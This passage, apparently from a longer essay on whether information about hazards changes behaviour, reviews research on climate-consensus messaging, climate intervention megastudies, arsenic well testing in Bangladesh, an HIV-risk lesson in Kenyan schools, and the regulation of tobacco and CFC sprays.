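The two explanations suggest much the same remedy for communicators. Kahan and colleagues recommend using messengers from different cultural groups and describing policies in ways that don't threaten anyone's values. A trusted messenger should help whether listeners are protecting their friendships or merely doubt the usual source. Warnings about ozone-depleting sprays led to legislation, so environmental hazards don't always have to end in a stalemate.

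### Telling people what scientists agree on

If people mainly defend their group's position, telling doubters that nearly all climate scientists disagree with them should do little good and might entrench them. Supporters of the gateway belief model predict that it will help. The model, set out in *The gateway (mis)belief model*, starts from the fact that many people underestimate how much scientists agree. A message such as "97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change" should first correct that estimate. The new estimate should then strengthen people's belief in climate change and make them worry about it more, and both should increase their support for public action.

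Experiments provide good evidence that telling people about the scientific consensus on climate change raises their estimates of scientific agreement. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) found an increase of 0.47 standard deviations, close to a medium effect.

In the same experiment, the message had a much smaller effect on beliefs about climate change, which rose by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations. Worry rose by 0.05, which could be due to chance, and the message had no direct effect on support for public action. It might still have increased support indirectly, by changing beliefs. But if about a fifth of the change in perceived agreement carries over into belief (0.10 out of 0.47), and a fifth of the change in belief carries over into support, support would rise by about 0.02 standard deviations.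 Very few experiments could detect an effect that small, and politicians would not notice it.

The message had a larger effect on right-leaning people and on those with little trust in climate scientists, presumably because their initial beliefs were less accurate. This is some evidence against a strong version of motivated reasoning, under which these people should have resisted the message most.

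The later steps are also harder to test than the first. Researchers can randomly assign the message, but not how much it changes someone's estimate of scientific agreement. They usually check whether people with higher estimates also hold stronger beliefs, but that correlation could have other causes. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* comes closer to testing the second step, because some participants read that 97% of climate scientists agree and others read that only 63% do.

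For vaccines, the final step, from perceiving scientific agreement to supporting vaccination, seems to fail. In *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, messages about scientific agreement raised people's estimates of it by about ten percentage points. People with higher estimates supported vaccination more, but the experiments gave no evidence that raising the estimate raised support. How far people revised their estimates depended on their earlier opinions and their trust in scientists, and did not detectably differ by ideology. That fits the rival explanation better than group loyalty, but this part of the study had only about 500 people and could easily have missed a modest effect of ideology.

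### Eleven interventions in 63 countries

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison of climate messages. The organisers narrowed 36 interventions proposed by behavioural scientists to eleven, each taking about five minutes or less. They randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of these or to a control group, which read a passage of literature.

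Everyone then answered questions about their belief in climate change and their support for policies such as a carbon tax. They also said whether they would share on social media a fact about how much eating less meat and dairy cuts emissions. Finally, they did a dull task, searching pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. For each page a participant finished, up to eight, the researchers paid for a real tree.

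| Outcome | Average level | Best intervention | Gain over the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0–100) | 85.7 | Making climate change feel closer | 2.3 points |
| Support for climate policy (0–100) | 72.2 | Writing a letter to a child, to be read in the future | 2.6 points |
| Willingness to share the fact | 57% | A "doom and gloom" message | 12.1% |
| Pages finished for trees (0–8) | 5.2 | None | None |

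The most effective intervention differed by outcome partly because the outcomes required different things of participants. One belief question was whether climate change "poses a serious threat to humanity", and a message that makes the threat seem closer in place and time directly addresses that question. The message worked best on people who were unsure, since those already convinced could not become much more so.

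Supporting climate policy requires more than believing in climate change, because a policy such as a carbon tax costs money. Most interventions in the trial raised support only among people who already accepted climate change to some degree. The exception, which worked on nearly everyone, was writing a letter to a child close to the participant about what the participant was doing for the climate. The letter may have worked because it gave people a personal reason to care without arguing about the science, but the trial didn't test that explanation.

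Sharing a fact takes one click, and Vlasceanu and colleagues cite evidence that negative content drives much of what people read in online news. The gloomy message made even sceptics more willing to share, but it reduced support for climate policy among people with low to moderate belief in climate change. Campaigners who judged the message by how widely it spread would have missed this harm.

No intervention increased tree planting, which took time and effort, and several reduced it, including the three that did best on the other outcomes. The simplest explanation is fatigue, because the interventions that reduced planting also took the longest. After adjusting for time spent, five interventions increased planting, including a message about scientific consensus. This result is only tentative, because the adjustment was exploratory and people who spend longer on a message probably differ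 from those who rush. Another possible explanation is that vivid accounts of disaster make planting one tree seem pointless.

The task also made it hard for an intervention to show an improvement, because 53% of people in the control group finished all eight pages, the maximum. Even so, the result is a warning against assuming from survey correlations that raising support for climate policy will lead people to plant more trees. Writing the letter raised support but reduced planting, even though people in every group who supported climate policy more also planted more trees.

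Few of the eleven interventions relied on facts alone, so the trial is only a partial test of the information deficit model. One that did corrected people's mistaken ideas about what others think of climate change, and it had no effect on belief, policy support or sharing. The consensus message seemed to raise policy support by 9% in Romania and lower it by 5% in Canada, but Romania's 411 participants were split across twelve groups, and about 34 people per group is far too few to support a conclusion about Romanians.

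### Teaching people to cut their emissions

Education has a similarly small effect on everyday behaviour, such as saving electricity or recycling. Albarracín and colleagues report a pooled effect of 0.09 for educational approaches to climate change mitigation, which means that about 54% of the people who received education did more of the targeted behaviour than the average person who did not receive it. The figure comes from *Field interventions for climate change mitigation behaviors* (Bergquist, Thiel and colleagues, 2023), which combined ten meta-analyses covering 430 studies.

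The estimated effect across all types of intervention was 0.18 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish successes. This amounts to about seven percentage points, but the gain was about two points in trials with more than 9,000 people. Comparing people with their neighbours and paying them worked best, and education and feedback worked worst.

Education may not be as far behind as this ranking suggests. *Meta-analysis of randomised controlled trials testing behavioural interventions to promote household action* (Nisa, Bélanger and colleagues, 2019) looked only at randomised trials and found an average effect of about 0.09 for all behavioural techniques combined, with no sign that it lasted after the programme ended. The match with the education figure is a coincidence, but such a small effect suggests that most kinds of persuasion do little to change household habits.

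Some people do lack facts that matter. *Climate action literacy interventions increase commitments to more effective mitigation behaviors* (2025) points out that many people rank recycling among the most effective things they can do, when changing how they travel would do far more. Correcting these mistakes increased commitments to more effective actions, but commitments are intentions rather than behaviour. In *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025), telling people the size of their own carbon footprint, a method that large environmental organisations promote, failed to change their behaviour.

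### Whether action seems worthwhile

Many Americans worry about climate change but do nothing political about it. One reason may be that they doubt the government would listen, which is a weak efficacy belief. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 messages on 31,324 US residents. One of the most effective messages described successful climate campaigns and the happiness people can gain from joining in. It raised a combined score for public advocacy, such as joining a newsletter or promising to attend a march, by ten percentage points.

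Much of that score consists of promises, but the team also delivered participants' letters to politicians. In the control group, 41% of people wrote one. A message that presented protecting the environment as patriotic raised the odds of writing by a factor of 1.27, which would bring the share to about 47%. Most messages had little effect on Republicans, but one about keeping America's nature pure and sacred, the kind of message Kahan and colleagues would have advised, increased their financial support for climate action. The team found no differences two weeks later, but only a quarter of the participants replied, so it may have missed some lasting effects.

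In *The narrative of policy change*, Page, Ruebeck and Walsh (2023) used an online survey experiment with about 6,000 Americans to compare facts about a political success with a story about one. All the participants accepted that humans cause climate change, none knew that the government had recently made substantial progress on it, and only 9% were Republicans. Some watched a video about the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in US history, which Congress had passed in August 2022. Others watched the same video followed by a five-minute cartoon about Annie, a young woman whose dog dies in a heatwave. She helps to organise a march, which attracts national news coverage and contributes to a new climate law.

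The facts alone barely raised people's belief that the government responds to citizens (by 0.07 standard deviations) and did not change their behavior. They also slightly reduced people's desire for further government action, perhaps because the problem seemed to be under control. Adding the story raised the belief by a further 0.5 standard deviations and made people sadder and angrier, but also more motivated.

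The story probably worked through both the belief and the emotions, because its effect on action shrank considerably when the researchers adjusted for either. This evidence is suggestive at best, since they had randomly assigned the story and not the emotions. Some of the effect remained one to four days later, in a survey that participants did not know was connected to the first. It may not last much longer. Lit Hub's *Does Climate Fiction Make a Difference?* describes another experiment in which stories changed readers' beliefs about climate change, but the effects were no longer detectable after a month.

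The actions were modest. Participants decided how much of an $80 prize they would give to climate lobbying groups if they won it, and the story raised the average from about $15 to $18. It also raised the share who clicked on a map of upcoming climate marches from about 8% to 12%, though nobody recorded whether they marched. About 15% of the control group clicked through to a website for emailing Congress, and the story had no detectable effect on the rate.

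## Arsenic in Bangladeshi wells and HIV risk in Kenyan schools

A Bangladeshi villager who learns that her well contains arsenic can protect her family by drawing water from a different one, whereas one person's choices barely affect the climate. Arsenic in water has no colour or taste, so the villager needs a test to detect it.

From the 1970s, Bangladesh's government and aid agencies promoted tube wells, pipes with a hand pump that bring up groundwater, because ponds and rivers were spreading cholera and other diarrhoeal diseases. In the 1990s, scientists realised that natural sediments were releasing arsenic into shallow groundwater across much of the country. Drinking this water for years can cause cancer and heart disease. Flanagan, Johnston and Zheng (2012), in *Arsenic in tube well water in Bangladesh*, report that 97% of rural people rely on tube wells and that 35 to 77 million people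 have had long-term exposure to arsenic.

Arsenic levels vary so much over short distances that most owners of a contaminated well live within walking distance of a clean one, as Krupoff, Mobarak and van Geen (2020) explain in *Evaluating Strategies to Reduce Arsenic Poisoning in South Asia*. A family can't tell from a general warning which pump to use, so somebody has to test each well. By 2005 a national campaign had painted 1.4 million wells red because their water exceeded Bangladesh's limit of 50 micrograms of arsenic per litre, and 3.5 million green.

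### Who switched wells

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Araihazar, a rural area near Dhaka where nearly half the wells were unsafe. Researchers sampled about 5,000 wells in 2000. The following year they told each household its result, fixed a metal placard to the well and explained the danger at village meetings. In 2002 Malgosia Madajewicz and colleagues surveyed 2,500 people in the area for a study published in 2007. Among households with unsafe wells, 60% said they had switched to another source, compared with 14% of households with safe wells, according to Opar, Pfaff and colleagues (2007) in *Responses of 6500 households to arsenic mitigation in Araihazar, Bangladesh*.

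The comparison households, whose wells were safe, had their wells tested too, so the gap of 46 percentage points probably reflects the test results rather than the researchers' attention. Wells were not assigned at random, and villages with cleaner water were richer, but Buchmann, Field and colleagues (2019) note in *Throwing the Baby out with the Drinking Water* that arsenic had little to do with wealth within a village. Learning that a well is safe also gives a family a new reason to keep using it, so the gap may exaggerate the effect of bad news compared with no news. Krupoff and colleagues report that in several evaluations, between a quarter and a half of exposed households stopped using contaminated wells after a test.

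Madajewicz and colleagues found that households that switched to a safe well spent fifteen times as long fetching water as before. The earlier trips were short, since the old pump usually stood beside the house, but women, who draw most of the water, did most of the extra walking.

Opar and colleagues surveyed about 6,500 households in the same area in 2004. They found that 65% of households with unsafe wells had switched, compared with 15% of those with safe wells. The most common reason for leaving a safe well was that it had stopped working. About nine in ten households knew whether their well was safe, so most of those who kept drinking from an unsafe well knew it was unsafe.

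Most of them said that the nearest safe well was too far away. Among households with a safe well within 50 metres, 68% had switched, compared with 44% of those more than 150 metres from one. After adjusting for arsenic levels and education, Opar and colleagues found that each extra 100 metres reduced switching by 18 percentage points. The real effect may be larger, because their map left out roughly 1,000 wells, so some households that seemed to have no safe well nearby may have had one.

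People also responded to the size of the danger. About half of households switched when their well was just over the limit, and about 80% when it was among the most contaminated. Income and wealth made no clear difference to whether they switched.

Some households switched wells without becoming any safer. About a fifth of those who left an unsafe well drilled a new one, often without testing it, and only 53% of wells installed after 2000 were safe. Of every 100 households with unsafe wells, 65 switched, about 14 of them to a new well, and six or seven of those 14 probably kept drinking too much arsenic.

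Urine tests confirm that exposure fell. *Reduction in urinary arsenic levels in response to arsenic mitigation efforts* reports a 46% drop in urinary arsenic among people who switched to a safe well, which closed about three quarters of the gap between them and people who had used safe wells all along. Huhmann (2019) describes a longer study of nearly 12,000 people in Araihazar. Among those who started with heavily contaminated wells, whether or not they switched, average urinary arsenic fell from 226 to 139 micrograms per litre over eight years. Among people with the cleanest wells, it stayed close to 50.

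### Which partners are riskier

In much of sub-Saharan Africa, teenage girls are at least three times as likely as teenage boys to have HIV, partly because some girls have sex with older men, who have had more years to become infected. In the early 2000s, Kenya's official curriculum for primary schools did not mention this. Its textbook advised pupils to "Avoid Sex" and "Say NO to sex before marriage", and left out condoms.

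Dupas (2011), in *Do Teenagers Respond to HIV Risk Information*, tested both the curriculum and a short lesson on the fact it omitted. Her trial covered 328 primary schools in western Kenya. In 2003 a random half of them had three teachers trained to teach the curriculum. In 2004 a charity called ICS sent a project officer to 71 schools, also chosen at random, about half of which had received the teacher training. The officer spent 40 minutes with the final-year pupils, who were about 15 years old. They filled in an anonymous questionnaire, watched a ten-minute cartoon about a shopkeeper who offers a schoolgirl gifts to lure her into sex, and discussed relationships with older men. The officer also wrote on the blackboard the share of people with HIV in Kisumu, a nearby city:

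| Age | Women and girls | Men and boys |
|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | 22% | 4% |
| 20–24 | 36% | 13% |
| 25–29 | 35% | 28% |
| 30–39 | 32% | 32% |

A man in his late twenties was seven times as likely to have HIV as a teenage boy. Before the session, only 29% of the girls knew that men over 25 were more likely to be infected than teenage boys.

New HIV infections were too rare at this age for the trial to detect a difference, so Dupas used pregnancies as a sign of unprotected sex. In schools without the session, 5.4% of girls had started childbearing within about a year. The session reduced this by 1.5 percentage points, or 28%, which amounts to about 18 fewer pregnancies among the 1,189 girls in the 71 schools. Chance alone would produce a difference that large slightly more than one time in twenty.

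The next table scales the results so that there are 100 pregnancies in the comparison schools.

| Father of the child | Comparison schools | Session on partners' ages | Teacher training |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5 years older than the girl | 48 | 18 | 61 |
| Up to 5 years older | 52 | 54 | 50 |
| All pregnancies | 100 | 72 | 111 |

Pregnancies by older men fell by about 62%, and pregnancies by younger partners hardly changed. The 62% figure is imprecise because it relies on the partners of only 134 girls, and the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 92%. None of the differences in the last column is distinguishable from chance.

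The teacher training increased pupils' knowledge of HIV but did not reduce the number of girls who became pregnant. Teachers who took part mentioned HIV more often in class, and two years later their pupils scored higher on questions about the disease.

A girl who hears that all sex outside marriage is dangerous can only abstain or disregard the advice. An older man also had more to offer her than a boy her own age. In 70% of the pregnancies in the comparison schools, the man had regularly given the girl money beforehand, and a girl who became pregnant was more likely to be married if the man was much older than she was. Girls could not tell which men had HIV, but the figures on the blackboard gave them a reason to prefer boys their own age, which was a much smaller change than giving up relationships.

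Pupils' own reports fit this account. Among girls who had gone on to secondary school and had a regular partner, 7.4% of those who had missed the session had a partner more than five years older, compared with almost none of those who had attended. But girls who had attended were also more likely to say they had ever had sex, at about 29% compared with 19%. Some may have concluded that sex with boys was safer than they had thought. Or they may just have answered more frankly, because the charity that ran the survey had already talked to them about sex.

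The trial can't prove that the figures made the difference. The cartoon portrayed older men as predators, and the project officers were young women whom the girls may have looked up to, whereas ordinary teachers taught the curriculum. Dupas argues persuasively that a general increase in fear of HIV would not have moved girls towards younger partners. The cartoon might have, though she thinks this unlikely. Showing some schools only the cartoon would have settled the matter.

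### A fact about one's own options

The well tests and the Kenyan session gave people new information about a choice they were already making, and they had a usable alternative. A genetic test result is also new and personal, but it doesn't show which of two wells or two partners is safer.

The alternative has to be one that people can keep using. Krupoff and colleagues describe a project that gave households a free, simple filter for removing arsenic from well water. Arsenic in their urine fell at first but returned to its old level within six months, and after a year households had abandoned 95% of the filters.

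Extra detail seems to add little once people have the main fact. *Impact of a randomized controlled trial in arsenic risk communication* (2012) describes a randomised trial in which some Bangladeshi households heard only whether their well was safe. Others also heard that less arsenic is better, both above and below the official limit. The fuller message did no better, and the trial was precise enough to rule out a large benefit.

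General warnings are still useful, because red paint on a pump means nothing to someone who has never heard of arsenic poisoning. Krupoff and colleagues cite studies in which more people switched wells when the test came with lessons about the disease. The Kenyan pupils must also have already known that HIV was worth avoiding, or the figures would not have interested them.

Testing wells is cheap where there are clean wells nearby. Krupoff and colleagues, drawing on an analysis by Jamil (2019), put its cost in Araihazar at about $1 for each person whose exposure fell. That assumes 60% of exposed people switch wells, but even if only a quarter did, the cost would be little more than $2. Deep wells, which reach groundwater with little arsenic, cost the government and charities $143 per person helped. They would have helped more people if they had been better placed. About a third were inaccessible,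 for example inside a private compound, and local politicians tended to have them built near their own homes.

Test results also go out of date when people replace their wells. The national campaign ended in 2005, and most households have installed new wells since. At least half the wells now in use have never been tested.

### Whether fewer people came to harm

People can change their behaviour in the intended way without reducing the total harm. In Kenya, older men whom the final-year girls turned down may have approached younger ones. Among girls in the year below who became pregnant, those at schools that hosted the session were about 17 percentage points more likely to have a partner more than ten years older. This result is uncertain because there were only about 140 such girls. Teaching the same facts to every year group might prevent the problem. Dupas had no data on what the men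 did next, so she could not estimate the effect on the spread of HIV.

The concern about the wells is more serious, because abandoning them may have killed children. Field, Glennerster and Hussam (2011) raised this possibility in an early version of *Throwing the Baby out with the Drinking Water*. The wells had replaced ponds and rivers full of germs. Water from a backyard pump contains few germs, and a family can drink it straight away. Water from a distant well sits in a pot at home, where dirty hands and cups contaminate it, and pond water is already dirty.

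In the 2019 version, Buchmann and colleagues estimate that child mortality after the campaign was 46% higher in households with an incentive to switch. The team studied 12,277 children born between 1980 and 2007 in Barisal, a heavily contaminated district. They tested the shallow well nearest to each home and compared families in the same village with and without arsenic in their wells. Children in the two groups died at almost the same rate before the campaign, but the rates quickly diverged afterwards.

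The increase also depended on whether there were deep wells nearby. Child deaths rose sharply among families with no deep wells within 400 metres, but did not rise measurably among families with a good supply within that distance. This makes other explanations harder to believe, because another cause would have to appear at the same time as the campaign, mainly affect families with arsenic in their wells, and do little harm near deep wells.

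Other research suggests the campaign helped babies. A column on Ideas for India, a website about economic policy, describes a study in which mothers in contaminated areas breastfed for longer after the campaign and infant health improved. Breast milk could protect babies while older children fell ill from dirty water, but this doesn't fully reconcile the studies, since Buchmann and colleagues found more deaths among infants too. In their 2020 review, Krupoff and colleagues present both findings and treat the increase in deaths as a hypothesis, though they cite only the 2011 version.

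Even a neighbour's low-arsenic well may carry some risk. In *Increase in Diarrheal Disease Associated with Arsenic Mitigation in Bangladesh*, Wu, van Geen and colleagues (2011) found 26% more diarrhoea among children who drank from shallow wells with very little arsenic than among those who drank from wells above the national limit. The wells may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison in Barisal. In *The Effect of Arsenic Mitigation Interventions on Disease Burden in Bangladesh*, Lokuge, Smith and colleagues (2004) had already modelled the trade-off. They expected diarrhoea to increase at first but overall disease to fall in the end.

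Whether the switch did more harm than good depends on how many people arsenic kills, which researchers also dispute. A study of more than 10,000 adults in Araihazar attributed about a fifth of deaths to arsenic, while Krupoff and colleagues cite an estimate of 6% of all deaths in Bangladesh. Buchmann and colleagues found no measurable effect of arsenic on life expectancy in their own data. They object to the Araihazar study because the cleaner wells there were in richer villages, where people would probably live longer anyway. That objection is reasonable, but it doesn't show that arsenic is harmless, and some of the diseases it causes take decades to appear.

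The campaign marked wells that contained arsenic but did not mark ponds that contained germs. In its 2004 arsenic policy, the government even preferred surface water to groundwater, partly out of an unfounded fear that deep wells were contaminated too. Buchmann and colleagues suggest that where the alternatives are dirty or distant, at least young children may be better off drinking from a shallow well that contains arsenic. A family with a deep well close to home can avoid both arsenic and germs.

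## Hazard information that led to law on cigarettes and ozone-depleting sprays

Unlike villagers who can switch to a safe well, smokers have no safe cigarette to switch to, and one shopper who gives up spray deodorant does almost nothing for the ozone layer. News about the dangers of cigarettes and ozone-depleting sprays changed what some people did, and it was followed by laws that changed the behaviour of people who had ignored the news or never heard it.

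### The evidence on smoking and the industry's reply

Two American surgeons linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and stronger studies followed in 1950. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* describes how the heads of the biggest US tobacco companies responded by founding the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in 1954 with the public relations man John W. Hill. Hill persuaded them to pay for science instead of avoiding it, and to use it to keep the link between smoking and disease in dispute. Researchers now call this manufactured doubt, which *The science of spin* defines as deliberately misrepresenting evidence to promote an agenda.

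Cigarette companies needed only to make people think that experts still disagreed about whether smoking was harmful. That gave smokers who did not want to quit a reason to continue, and it let legislators who wanted to avoid a fight call for more research. The companies also targeted legislators directly. According to *Harmful Marketing*, in states that were considering limits on marketing to the young, the industry ran a campaign that supposedly helped parents keep their children from smoking but was really meant to reassure politicians that they did not need to regulate. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the major companies had formed a continuing illegal "enterprise", according to a study of the industry's efforts to influence a report for the Food and Drug Administration.

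This history suggests that facts about hazards do matter. Tobacco companies are unlikely to have spent decades paying to create doubt that smoking causes cancer unless they expected the facts to affect sales or laws.

On 11 January 1964 Luther Terry, the US surgeon general, released his advisory committee's report on smoking. The committee drew on more than 7,000 articles and concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men and probably in women, according to the CDC's *A History of the Surgeon General's Reports on Smoking and Health*. Terry, a longtime smoker, held the press conference on a Saturday, partly to limit the effect on the stock market (Harvard Health, *Surgeon General's 1964 report*, 2014).

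In a survey cited by the CDC (2024), 77% of light smokers thought the link between smoking and disease was proven, compared with 58% of moderate smokers and 52% of heavy smokers. Heavy smokers may have doubted the link because they had the most to give up. But smokers who believed it may also have cut down and become light smokers, and a single survey can't show which came first.

### How fast smoking fell

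The *Washington Examiner*'s *Glance* (2014) lists the main laws alongside the smoking rates of the time. Congress required warning labels in 1965, and cigarette commercials stopped airing on television and radio in 1971. Aspen, Colorado, became the first US city to ban smoking in restaurants in 1987. In 1998, cigarette makers agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion. The table adds later figures from the CDC, CSP Daily News' *Adult cigarette smoking rate hits all time low overall*, and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Adult Cigarette Smoking Rate Falls to Historic Low* (2026).

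| Year | US adults who smoked | Average fall per year since the previous row | Fall per year as a share of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 42.4% | – | – |
| 1987 | 28.8% | 0.6 points | 1.7% |
| 1998 | 24.1% | 0.4 points | 1.6% |
| 2005 | 20.9% | 0.5 points | 2.0% |
| 2013 | 17.8% | 0.4 points | 2.0% |
| 2021 | 11.5% | 0.8 points | 5.3% |
| 2024 | 9.9% | 0.5 points | 4.9% |

By 2025 the rate was down to 9%, according to WTOP's *US adult cigarette smoking rate hits another all time low* (2026).

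Smoking fell for sixty years after 1964, and in proportion it fell fastest after 2013, when very few adults can have been hearing about lung cancer for the first time. If smokers had only needed the facts, smoking should have dropped steeply after 1964 and then levelled off. Information could still have worked slowly, by discouraging each new generation of teenagers from starting while older smokers quit or died. E-cigarettes, which about 7% of adults now use, may also have contributed to the recent decline.

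In *Education, Information, and Smoking Decisions*, de Walque (2010) reconstructed Americans' smoking histories and found that after 1950 smoking declined earliest and most among college graduates. By 1974, national surveys showed that about 27% of college graduates smoked, compared with about 44% of adults who had not finished high school. This is some of the better evidence that news of the hazard mattered, because cigarette taxes do not vary with education. However, graduates differ from other people in many ways, and those who quit probably have more friends who are also quitting.

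### What each measure contributed

In *The Effects of the Anti-Smoking Campaign on Cigarette Consumption*, Warner (1977) estimated that major news events such as the 1964 report briefly cut cigarette consumption per adult by 4 to 5%. He thought that years of steady publicity, backed by other policies, had a much larger effect, and that without them Americans would have smoked 20 to 30% more in 1975. That estimate depends on his guess about how smoking would have grown if nobody had warned against it.

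From 1967, American television broadcasters that carried cigarette commercials also had to give free time to messages against smoking, and cigarette consumption per adult fell. When a ban ended the commercials in 1971, most of the free messages ended too, and consumption rose slightly for a couple of years. The warnings may have reduced smoking more than the commercials increased it. Other things also changed in those years, so this natural experiment provides only limited evidence.

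The effect of the first pack warnings is nearly impossible to measure because they appeared on every packet in the country at about the same time, but researchers can compare one kind of warning with another. *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings* (Noar, Hall and colleagues, 2015) brought together 37 experiments that compared pictures with text. Many such experiments measure intentions but not behaviour. For example, *Reactions to Pictorial and Text Cigarette Pack Warning Labels among Chinese Smokers* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) found that pictures were associated with stronger intentions to quit, but did not track who quit.

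For *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior*, Brewer, Hall and colleagues (2016) recruited 2,149 smokers in North Carolina and California and followed them for four weeks. Participants brought in an eight-day supply of cigarettes each week, according to *Social Interactions as a Source of Information about E-Cigarettes*, a study of the same smokers. Researchers stuck pictorial warnings on the top half of the front and back of some people's packets, and text warnings on the side of other people's. During the four weeks, 40% of the picture group tried to quit, compared with 34% of the text group. At the end, 5.7% of the picture group and 3.8% of the text group had not smoked for at least a week.

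That is 19 extra people per 1,000, which would be a large number if it held across a whole country. The effect may not last, since smokers often relapse after a week or a month. The pictures were also larger and more prominent than the text, which may account for part of the gain. Almost all of these smokers must already have known that cigarettes are dangerous, so the pictures probably worked by reminding them of the danger every time they reached for the packet.

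Higher cigarette prices affect people whether or not they read the warnings on the packet. In rich countries, a 10% price rise typically reduces sales by about 4%. Smoking bans help too. Fichtenberg and Glantz (2002), in *Effect of smoke-free workplaces on smoking behaviour*, pooled 26 studies and found that the share of workers who smoked was about 3.8 percentage points lower when the workplace was smoke-free. Few of these studies were randomised experiments, so part of the difference may arise because employers with few smokers find it easier to ban smoking.

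These figures can't be added up to explain the fall from 42% to 9%. A tax works partly because information has already made some smokers half want to quit, and voters who dislike smoking are more likely to elect politicians who tax it. According to HCPLive (2024), tobacco control prevented about 8 million early deaths in the United States between 1964 and 2012. That total covers all the measures, and no study can determine how many of those deaths were prevented by the news alone.

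### Spray cans

The story of ozone-depleting sprays is shorter, and the alternatives to them were much easier to accept. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans because they were neither poisonous nor flammable. CFCs are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere intact. Ultraviolet light then breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone without being used up, so one atom can destroy a great many molecules. Ozone shields the ground from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1971 scientists had estimated that losing 1% of the ozone would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year.

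Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, writes that American consumers responded to the news by cutting their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported a smaller fall in *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978), with CFC releases from aerosols dropping 41%, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977. Either way, a large fall came before the ban took effect in October 1978.

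Shoppers, manufacturers and legislators all contributed to the decline in CFC sprays before the national ban. On 17 June 1975 the chief executive of SC Johnson, which makes household sprays, announced that the company had removed CFC propellants from its production lines. Other large firms followed. Oregon banned CFC sprays, and legislators in a dozen states introduced bills to regulate them. By 1977 manufacturers knew that a national ban was coming, so some of the decline was an early effect of that ban.

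Shoppers saved money by giving up CFC sprays. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), one of the three agencies behind the ban, reported that sprays without CFCs typically sold for 8 to 19 cents less. Sunstein adds that skin cancer is easy to picture, and that nobody's daily life depends on an aerosol. Few of the other hazards discussed so far had a remedy that was both cheaper and just as good.

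Officials needed more persuading than shoppers did. In July 1975 the Consumer Product Safety Commission voted 3 to 2 against a petition to ban CFC sprays, but it granted the petition after the National Academy of Sciences confirmed in September 1976 that CFCs affect the ozone layer. According to Sunstein, the ban then cut US production of CFC aerosols by nearly 95%.

The boycott and the ban did not address other uses of CFCs. Rabin (1981), in *EPA Regulation of Chlorofluorocarbons*, reports that American production for those uses was growing by about 7% a year, enough to double output in about ten years. Manufacturers used these CFCs in refrigerators and car air conditioners, to clean circuit boards, and to make furniture foam, and someone buying a sofa can't see which gas the factory used to make the foam.

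### DuPont and the Montreal Protocol

In the early 1980s the National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss from about 16% to between 2 and 4%. In 1982 American delegates to international talks indicated that they would not have banned the sprays if they had known this in 1977. Their view was reasonable on the evidence available in 1982, and it shows that more information can also weaken the case for a law.

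DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had meanwhile stopped paying for research on substitutes. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) explains that the company's scientists had found several by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too expensive to compete while ordinary CFCs remained legal.

In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than 40% since the 1960s, as the National Academies' *The Ozone Layer and Ultraviolet Radiation* recounts. No model had predicted this, and scientists disagreed about the cause. But the ozone hole alarmed the public and politicians in a way that a gradual decline had not. In 1986 two DuPont scientists calculated that continued growth in CFCs would significantly deplete the ozone layer in almost every scenario they tried. That September the company announced its support for international limits.

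DuPont also had good commercial reasons to want regulation. The price of CFCs, after inflation, had not risen in more than ten years. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few rivals had the skill to make them. No customer would pay that price voluntarily, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. Customers could afford the substitutes because the gas made up only a small part of the cost of their products. If a $500 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFCs, a substitute at ten times the price would add $18.

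Fewer than half a dozen companies dominated the CFC business worldwide, which made an agreement easier to reach and presumably to police. The American government was divided until its economists compared costs and benefits. They concluded that preventing deaths from skin cancer was worth far more than the controls would cost, and the EPA agreed. Sunstein argues that the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had done so.

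In September 1987 the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halving production and imports of certain CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998, according to the EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1993). Firm proof that chlorine caused the ozone hole came only after the signing. In March 1988 a scientific panel confirmed that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Its managers insisted that they had acted only because of the science. Maxwell and Briscoe are sceptical, because DuPont had committed to substitutes two years earlier and knew that stricter rules were coming. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000.

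### Whether information made the difference

In both cases the information came before the laws, but that does not prove it caused them, since no one can observe what would have happened if Molina and Rowland had never published. The Dialogue Earth article *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues that substitutes made the treaty possible and that public concern mattered little. In a US poll taken a few months after the signing, the ozone layer ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems. Newspapers rarely mentioned it between 1977 and 1985, and in 1980 DuPont patented a way to make the leading substitute.

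The article is right that the public was not clamouring for a treaty in 1987, but its evidence leaves out the earlier years, when the public mattered most. The boycott and the spray ban had already made CFCs less profitable and set companies looking for replacements. An issue can also rank low and still have wide support, since a politician can safely back a measure that voters approve of but seldom think about. Substitutes made it affordable to act, but they don't explain the treaty by themselves. Nobody had any reason to replace a cheap, safe and effective gas with one costing several times as much until scientists found that CFCs destroyed ozone.

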